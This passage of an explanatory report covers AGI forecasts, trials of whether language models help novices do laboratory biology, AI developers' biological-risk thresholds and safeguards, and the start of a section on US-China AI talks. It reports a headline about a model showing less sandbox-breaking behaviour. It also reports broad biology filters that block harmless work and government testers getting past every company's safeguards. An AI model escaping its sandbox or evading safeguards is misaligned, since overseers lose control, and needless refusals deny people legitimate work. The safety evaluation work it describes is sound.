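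The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR's range for overall progress is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, it would have multiplied progress by about 1.2 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. At the low end, the November speed-up would be no bigger than the one the group assumed for May.

Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. They have not determined why their earlier model was wrong. Their argument that progress has been faster than they expected is stronger than their case for any particular month. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

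### Definitions or beliefs

Some of the spread in these dates comes from differing definitions of AGI. The two Metaculus medians from the same day are about four years apart.

Differences in definition cannot explain the largest gap between forecasts. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to beat only the 90th-percentile professional, and not on every task. Yet the Institute's median expert expects it about two decades after the AI Futures Project expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

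The Institute's definition is also stricter because it limits the price and requires commercial release and the panel's agreement. These conditions could add a few years if a company kept its best system private or could run it only at great expense, but they are unlikely to add twenty. Most of the gap must come from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve, especially about whether it will speed up its own development.

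Forecasts can differ widely even for a single definition. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance, using its own more precise definition.

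Differences in when people answered may explain some of the remaining gap. The Institute's panel finished six months before METR published its study of Anthropic, which the AI Futures Project calls the biggest reason for its new forecast dates.

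## Whether language models help people do biology

Researchers have used written exams, computer-based trials and laboratory trials to test whether existing language models help people do biology. Models do very well on the exams and help novices a great deal with computer-based tasks. They have helped much less in the laboratory, where the trials were too small to measure the benefit well.

### What a written test measures

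The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

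In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), gives the scores as 43.8% for the best model and 22.1% for the virologists.

These percentages look low because an answer earns credit only if it is completely right. With five statements, a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would score about 22%, and at 85% they would score about 44%. The model's doubled score may therefore reflect a much smaller advantage on each statement.

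The test also leaves out some of the work a novice would have to do. An expert has already noticed that something went wrong, decided which details matter and described the problem in technical language. A novice in a laboratory would have to do all of that before asking a model for help, then recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often treat such exams as predictions of how useful a model would be to novices, although experts wrote the questions for other experts.

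### Novices at a computer

The first controlled studies found little benefit. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 made written answers at most slightly more accurate than the internet did, a difference that could have been due to chance. They also cite an exercise by RAND, an American research institute, which found no significant difference between the plans teams wrote with and without a language model.

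Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found a much larger effect with models from 2025. They gave novices eight sets of difficult biology tasks and up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The others had only the internet, with AI search summaries turned off.

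Zhang and colleagues report that novices' accuracy rose from approximately 5% without models to over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as many correct answers. The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 5% chance of being right means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%, and the interval corresponds to accuracy between about 12% and 27%.

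The benefit varied greatly from task to task.

| Task | Novices with the internet only | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A biological design task that required programming | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models also beat the experts, who scored 22.2% without models. They beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. These results do not show that the novices were as capable as virologists, because the novices had ample time while the experts had at most half an hour per question, and the novices could submit correct answers they did not understand.

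The exception in the last row may be informative. In that task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper that contained the key method, and the models then added nothing measurable. Much of the benefit elsewhere may therefore have come from finding and combining information, which matters less once somebody has the right paper. (The researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake and scored refusals by the models as zero, so this task is weaker evidence than the others.)

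Models alone often did better than the people using them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to believe when models gave conflicting answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one, so checking can lead them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

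Having a model made novices more confident, and their confidence predicted their accuracy somewhat better than the control group's did. It was still a poor guide, since participants with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain. A confident mistake that would lose a mark on a written test might waste days of work in a laboratory.

The study's results are less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, answered the written questions. They alternated between working with and without models, which controls for differences in ability, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did the long tasks, usually one each. Some participants in both groups had previously worked on testing or prompting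 language models, so they may have used them better than most novices would.

Safety filters did not hinder participants much. About 90% of those with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the filters, although this measure depends on what people chose to write down.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The post for METR, by a co-author of the main laboratory trial, explains that researchers ran the trial because of the high exam scores. They did not know whether novices could use a model to do practical work they could not otherwise have done.

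Hong and colleagues ran the trial with the research organisation Active Site between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that together represented the main steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, and told the goal of each task. They received no written procedures or teaching, and had to work out which of the available materials to use.

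The trial was unusually careful. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the participants began, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups. The developers' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous requests, were switched off, so blocked requests cannot explain a weak result.

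The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The models may have helped with the first of these tasks. In the group with models, 53 people grew cells successfully, compared with 42 in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% versus 63%. One significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence by itself, but the group with models also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts.

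People with models also tended to get further in tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* counts 16 of 17, so the number depends on how one divides the work. The steps are not independent, because somebody who falls behind early will miss all the later ones. A lead at 21 steps is therefore much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

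### What four successes against five can show

The main result doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people succeeded in either group. If one more person with models had succeeded, five people in each group would have done so.

If models doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, about ten people with models and five without them would succeed on average. But even if models made no difference, chance would give the group with models a lead at least that large about 14% of the time when 15 people succeeded in total. With five successes in the control group, the group with models needed 13, more than two and a half times as many, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

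Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 250 to 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned a stronger test. They expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of people with models to succeed, and at rates like those, about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports on a companion study in which forecasters predicted the trial's results. Hong and colleagues give those predictions as 12% success without models and 27% with them. The forecasters overestimated how much the models would help people, although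 forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast models improve on tests.

The observed ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. From a starting rate of 6.6%, that interval ranges from a fall to 1.6% to a rise to 17%. The trial is therefore evidence against a fivefold improvement in the whole sequence, but it does not rule out a doubling.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, so that the frequent successes in growing cells could inform the estimates for tasks where success was rarer. They estimated that language models would make success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

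This estimate is more useful than simply comparing four with five, but it depends on more assumptions. Hong and colleagues chose the method after seeing that there was too little data for the original one, and the method treats the five tasks as related examples of a single type. Other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar pooled results but differed on individual tasks. The language models most likely provide a modest benefit, although the data are also compatible with no benefit.

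*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, with results more favorable to the models. Ten employees without laboratory experience were asked to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

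With so few people, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, which could have hidden some of the difference between the groups. After a second attempt, one more person in each group had succeeded, which should bring the totals to four and two, but the paper gives the control group's total as three. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study mainly as a test of whether such trials are feasible, and they argue that future trials should record how models help or mislead people instead of focusing on statistical significance.

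### Why the laboratory results were weaker

The gap between the computer and laboratory results is partly due to the studies' different measures. Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 is a ratio of odds, while Hong and colleagues' 1.4 is a ratio of success rates. Converted to a ratio of success rates, the computer study's result is about 3.4 times as many correct answers, which is still above the top of the laboratory interval, 2.62. The lower end of the computer study's interval converts to about 2.4, so the two ranges overlap only slightly and the remaining gap is probably real.

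The traditional explanation is that lab work requires hands-on skill. Participants in the trial had to handle tiny volumes of liquid, keep cells uncontaminated and judge by eye whether they were healthy. Text teaches these skills poorly, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Romero-Severson and colleagues found a related problem with an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away when they switched to o1.

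Some biosecurity researchers think that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio colleagues distinguish basic laboratory skill from expert judgement. They estimate that people can learn manual techniques within weeks, even unsupervised, but need years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They point to the many students and amateurs who have learned the basics.

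Most of those students had teachers, so their success is weak evidence about people working alone. The trial provides better evidence, and it supports part of the argument. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a language model, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence. The distinction between routine technique and harder skills therefore seems sound, and anyone who claims that "hands-on skill" protects against misuse should specify which skill they mean.

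*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND published on 6 November 2026, suggests that the models themselves caused many of the failures. It draws on the notebooks and chat logs of participants who had access to models during the DNA task. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

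The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this stage as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 succeeded, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

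This makes lack of skill a less complete explanation. But correct advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even at that rate, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded at this task instead of 12, and they would still have had to complete the others.

How people used the models also mattered. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models gave much less reliable answers to poorly written questions, and novices tend to write poor questions because they do not yet know which details are relevant. In the cell-growing task, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping,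 while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

The choice of tasks also accounts for some of the gap. Written tests consist of questions that text can answer, which suit language models best. Participants in the laboratory trial had at most 156 hours, about four ordinary working weeks, and could not study outside the sessions. A more determined person could continue for longer, and the advantage that models gave people on intermediate steps might then result in more completed tasks. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the parts into one project. Someone working alone would face obstacles that the trial left out, and nobody knows how much a model would help with those.

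### Whether experts gain more

Both trials recruited novices, and some specialists think this is the wrong group to study. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London argues that AI amplifies existing expertise and does not remove the need for it (quoted from the Guardian in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*). Trained people already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. They can also ask precise questions and reject bad answers, so they avoid many of the mistakes that held the novices back.

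How many more successes a model produces depends partly on how likely its users were to succeed without it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of completing a difficult project, and 100 experts each have a one-in-a-hundred chance. A model that makes the novices ten times as likely to succeed raises their expected number of successes from 0.01 to 0.1. A model that makes the experts only 1.5 times as likely to succeed raises theirs from 1 to 1.5, which is over five times as large an increase.

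The reply is that very few experts want to do harm, while an enormous number of people might gain some ability from a model. If the example included enough novices, or a model good enough to get them past the hardest step, novices would account for most of the added successes. The dispute therefore depends partly on people's motives, which laboratory trials cannot measure.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people between novice and specialist may see the largest relative gain. Someone with basic university training in biology can ask better questions than a novice but still has a lot to learn. A scientist from a neighbouring field could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while a specialist would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. They add that a small improvement for a well-equipped state programme could matter more than a large one for a person working alone. These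 expectations are reasonable, but nobody has tested them together in one study.

The trials that did include experts involved only written work. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4, accuracy scores rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students, but neither increase was statistically significant. In 2026, Anthropic reported a planning exercise it had run to test its own models with 33 biologists. Those with access to the models scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was significant, but the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable.

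These results fit the view that trained people benefit from language models, and benefited more from the 2026 models than from GPT-4, but the two exercises were too different to compare directly. No published controlled trial appears to have measured how much models help trained biologists in a laboratory. Many experts could complete a harmless standard procedure without help, so researchers would have to set harder problems or measure the time and materials saved.

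### Whether stronger models give more help

Published studies of uplift used different people, tasks and scoring, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing their estimates directly. Together, the studies seem to show uplift rising over time, since GPT-4 gave no clear benefit in 2024, while novices with 2025 models scored more than three times as high as the control group on computer tasks. The laboratory results show how such comparisons can mislead. Three of five people succeeded with o1 in the Los Alamos pilot, but only four of 77 succeeded with newer models in the larger trial, because its tasks were far harder.

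A fairer comparison gives the same test to several generations of models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND did this in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), using a statistical model similar to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found that many questions no longer distinguish between models, and recent gains were concentrated in the difficult questions that may matter most for real risks. An average score can hide this pattern. For example, if models already answer the 80 easier questions on a 100-question test correctly, and improve from 2 to 10 correct answers on the 20 hard ones, their average rises only from 82% to 90% even though their score on the hard questions has increased fivefold.

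Newer tests are designed to be closer to ordinary laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments, including the failed and ambiguous results that published papers tend to leave out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas. The novices in the trial also needed to interpret results, but in these tasks the model is given data that has already been collected, and no person has to act on its answer.

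The reanalysis of the 2025 trial is the most direct evidence on whether newer models help people more in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors that misled participants and handle poorly written questions better. If so, the same novices would probably get more help today. The reanalysis cannot show how much more, because people who receive a correct plan may still fail to carry it out.

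As with the general capability tests, even a clear increase from one model generation to the next would not show that scale caused it. Nobody has published a human trial comparing models that differed only in size or training compute.

In the computer study, people often achieved less with the models than the models could have achieved alone. Novices would need less skill to benefit from a newer model if it prompted them for missing details, detected mistakes in photographs or did the computer work itself. Automation could also take over some of the manual work, which would reduce the manual skill needed, although people would still have to obtain and run the equipment. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which code written by one of OpenAI's smaller models directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly.

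No published laboratory trial has yet tested novices with models released in 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety document for that model includes an evaluation of simulated laboratory work with no human participants. The largest human trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared six months later, the models its participants had used were no longer the best available.

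RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes such studies as snapshots. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says there that it is hard to test how much a model contributes to the whole path from an idea to an attack. Researchers measure parts of that path and have to judge what the results imply about the whole. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters to make such a judgement. They predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the 2025 trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They expected the risk to rise less than novices' success, which makes sense if other obstacles remain.

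## How developers and governments judge the biological risk

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and with what restrictions, before anyone has run a laboratory trial with it. They therefore rely on quicker, less direct evidence and judge the model against capability thresholds they set in advance.

### How a company reaches a decision

Anthropic first describes who might misuse a model, what they might make and how much help from the model would make a difference. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to produce and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise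 need to develop a new one.

The "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework resembles CB-1, but OpenAI measures a model's help relative to the tools available in 2021. If developers instead compared each new model with those their competitors already sold, each release would seem to add almost nothing, even if all of them together had made a large difference.

The company then tests the model with written exams, automated tasks and exercises in which specialists try to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic runs many of these tests on a version without the usual refusal training, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Its experts rate the help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert).

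Such tests seldom establish whether a model is dangerous, so companies also need a rule for doubtful cases. The policy Anthropic applied in May 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. The reasoning is that it is better to inconvenience biologists with unnecessary safeguards than to omit safeguards whose absence could contribute to a catastrophe.

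Under this rule, when a company treats a model as having reached a threshold, outsiders may be able to conclude only that the company could not rule it out. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices would have left a company in that position, because the trial found no clear benefit but could not exclude a doubling of the success rate.

### The decisions since May 2025

Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, though it said it had not determined whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing because it expected near-future models to be increasingly likely to reach the threshold for these safeguards. The safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous material and security controls against theft of the model's weights,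 since a thief could run the model without any filters.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, it made the same decision about GPT-5, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level for this kind of help. Both companies added safeguards.

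Three leading developers had thus reached similar decisions in about three months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tested models of similar ability and all tended to treat doubt as a reason for caution.

| Date | Model | Help with known weapons | Help with novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Not ruled out | Further protections judged unnecessary |
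| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as "High" | Below OpenAI's "Critical" level |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1 | CB-2 not reached |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as CB-1 | CB-2 not reached |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Treated as CB-1 | CB-2 not reached |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Biology safeguards kept | CB-2 not reached |

Anthropic has become more confident about CB-1, though how much is unclear. In the executive summary of its September card, it judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed discussion it says only that it "conservatively" treats such models as having them and that it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold.

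The precaution now covers much smaller models. In its model summaries, Anthropic (2026) treats Haiku 5.5, a small model built for speed, as having reached CB-1, seventeen months after the company first took this precaution with its most capable model at the time. It assessed Haiku 5.5 in this area with automated tests only, because the model is not at the frontier.

### The dispute over novel weapons

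Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is based mostly on what experts found when they used it. The biologists gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 produces few new ideas, is poor at strategic judgment and expresses confidence that doesn't match the reliability of its answers. It also makes mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

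Another exercise, run by Frontier Design Group with Anthropic, gave less reassuring results. Five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with a specialist in using LLMs. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The experts' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team of generalists beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

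The CB-2 threshold is about replacing a specialist. Still, this test was one planning task with five teams and no comparison group working without the model, and nobody had to carry out the plans. The specialists also noticed some technical problems that the model had missed.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 includes a similar exercise, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on his blog, thezvi. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. The participants had 16 hours, or two working days, so the estimate implies that the model made the work about seven times faster. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model helped people produce weak plans much more quickly, which falls short of replacing a leading scientist.

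Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed its decision. Without a stated cutoff, Anthropic can judge each model to be below the threshold even if each is slightly more capable than the last, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is applying the same standard each time.

Anthropic has also changed the wording of its novel-weapons threshold, which its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the policy updates made since the previous report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant people and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may significantly help such people without meeting the new definition.

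Anthropic had said something similar in June, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5. It stated that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model did not reach CB-2. That statement nearly satisfies the old wording. A model judged to be below CB-2 may therefore still give experts significant help.

A reasonable defence of the change is that "significantly help" is so vague that a good search engine might qualify, while evaluators can at least try to compare a model with a specialist. In *Anthropic Risk Report* on thezvi, Mowshowitz accepts that a model substituting for a specialist is the main threat to consider, but worries about ignoring the others. For example, a model might greatly speed up a team that already has a specialist.

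### What the decisions change in practice

Safeguards depend on more than the thresholds. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 but still restricted their help with biology research that could serve good or harmful ends. It offers each of these models in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards.

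Broad filters also block much harmless work. Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but still bars sensitive subjects such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a further fall of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. When Fable blocks a biology request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead.

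Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as the earlier ones. The number of blocks cannot confirm this, because it would fall whether the filters stopped blocking innocent questions or started missing dangerous ones. Testers have to attack the filters to find out which has happened. The filters also don't cover every conversation. According to the headline of an article in The Next Web, Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without them.

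### How far outsiders have checked

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in its September card. Outside organisations designed some of them and outside experts took part in the exercises, but Anthropic interpreted the results and made the decision. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design also tested the underlying model before the November release. Those tests may not have covered biological risk.

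In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that novices with access to a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology task as those with only the internet. The institute also found a way around companies' safeguards in every system it tested, but doing so had become much harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get around the biological safeguards rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

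The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. It is cautious about how much such help increases the danger, because it is hard to know how much practical obstacles still hold attackers back. The report reviews existing evidence, including the companies' own, so its agreement with their findings is not a separate test of them.

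Governments have intervened more forcefully over cybersecurity. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the United States restricted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic improved the filters for cybersecurity tasks.

Outsiders have confirmed that models contain a great deal of biological knowledge and help novices with written plans, and that skilled people can defeat the models' safeguards. They have had much less opportunity to check the judgement that no model reaches CB-2. No outside body appears to have repeated the expert exercises behind that judgement and published the results.

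### Biological design models

The companies' thresholds apply to LLMs, but other AI systems also matter for biology. Biological design models learn from data such as protein structures and genetic sequences to predict what a molecule will do or propose new molecules. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best known. Researchers use such models to develop medicines and enzymes, but some of the same abilities could help someone design something harmful.

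University researchers build many of these models and publish them openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an assessment that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that about three in five of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Companies' restrictions on their LLMs do not apply to downloaded design models.

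An LLM can explain biology to a novice, while a design model mainly extends what a trained scientist can do. A novice would not know which design model to use, how to run it or whether to believe the result. An LLM that can operate the design model removes part of that obstacle by choosing the software, writing the code, examining the output and trying again. It also lets an expert consider many more possibilities in the same time.

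The output is only a prediction, so somebody has to make the molecule and test it. The LLM also has to judge which predictions are worth pursuing, and current models are weak at this. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 outperformed two larger models on part of a test of predicting how biological sequences behave, but struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

If a person needs a company's LLM to operate an open biological design tool, the company can refuse the request or notice a suspicious pattern. That safeguard disappears once an open-weight LLM can do the same work. Better biological data and methods also improve design models, so a plateau in LLMs would not necessarily stop design models from improving.

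### Why attacks might remain rare

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to a biological attack, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a long time to work undetected. Many synthetic DNA companies check their customers and orders. Very few people want to cause mass death, and most of those who do choose simpler weapons. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that the LLMs and biological tools of that time posed no immediate risk.

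Two past cases give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s but failed to cause mass casualties with them. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a government biodefence scientist had sent them. Together, the cases suggest that skill matters a great deal, because a well-resourced group failed where a specialist apparently succeeded.

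But the anthrax case also shows that people with the skill to do harm sometimes intend to do it. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO says the company had added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict such research. This is Anthropic's own account, and the scientists may not have intended to build a weapon. Still, the report is a reason not to assume that only untrained people would misuse a model.

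The other reply is that a small change in the probability of a rare event can matter if the event is terrible enough. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if LLMs could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the chances are about 3% and 14%. The Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had probably already matched such a team, years before most of the experts expected.

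A fivefold increase is probably too high for 2025 models, since forecasters later overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. The same experts thought that safeguards on companies' models, together with compulsory screening of DNA orders, would bring the yearly risk back down to 0.4%. The barriers that sceptics point to therefore depend partly on policy, and governments can strengthen them without slowing AI.

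### Whether the danger depends on AGI

The definition of CB-1 does not require AGI. The person supplies the goal, the persistence and the physical work, so the model only has to help them through the steps where they would otherwise fail. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) describes how GPT-5 improved a routine and harmless laboratory procedure while scientists carried out the experiments. OpenAI uses this work to inform its assessments of biological risk. GPT-5 was far from AGI by any of the definitions discussed earlier.

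No one has proven that today's models give novices enough practical help to make an attack much more likely. The missing evidence is about laboratory work and people's behaviour, and it could emerge without any increase in models' general intelligence. A modest improvement in a model's ability to spot a beginner's mistakes might raise the risk more than a large improvement in its mathematics.

CB-2 has more in common with AGI. The weaknesses that Anthropic says keep its models below that threshold, such as poor judgement and a lack of new ideas, resemble the lack of "research taste" that OpenAI's researchers complain about. If scaling cannot fix these weaknesses, both AGI and CB-2 may stay out of reach for longer, though models can still help with known weapons. But a model could also gain that judgement in biology alone, and the team using it would do everything else.

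A system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's standard for AGI across the whole economy could still fall short of CB-2 in biology. The institute's standard is the 90th-percentile professional, whereas CB-2 requires a substitute for a handful of the world's best specialists.

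## What has brought the United States and China to talk about AI

A company's safeguards protect only its own models, and people in one country can misuse a model built in another. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, therefore have a reason to discuss the risks with each other. They have had that reason for years but have held official talks only at certain times. The pace of AI progress affects diplomacy directly if the two countries talk when new capabilities alarm them, but matters less if they talk mainly to improve trade or because their leaders get on.

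### Geneva and Lima

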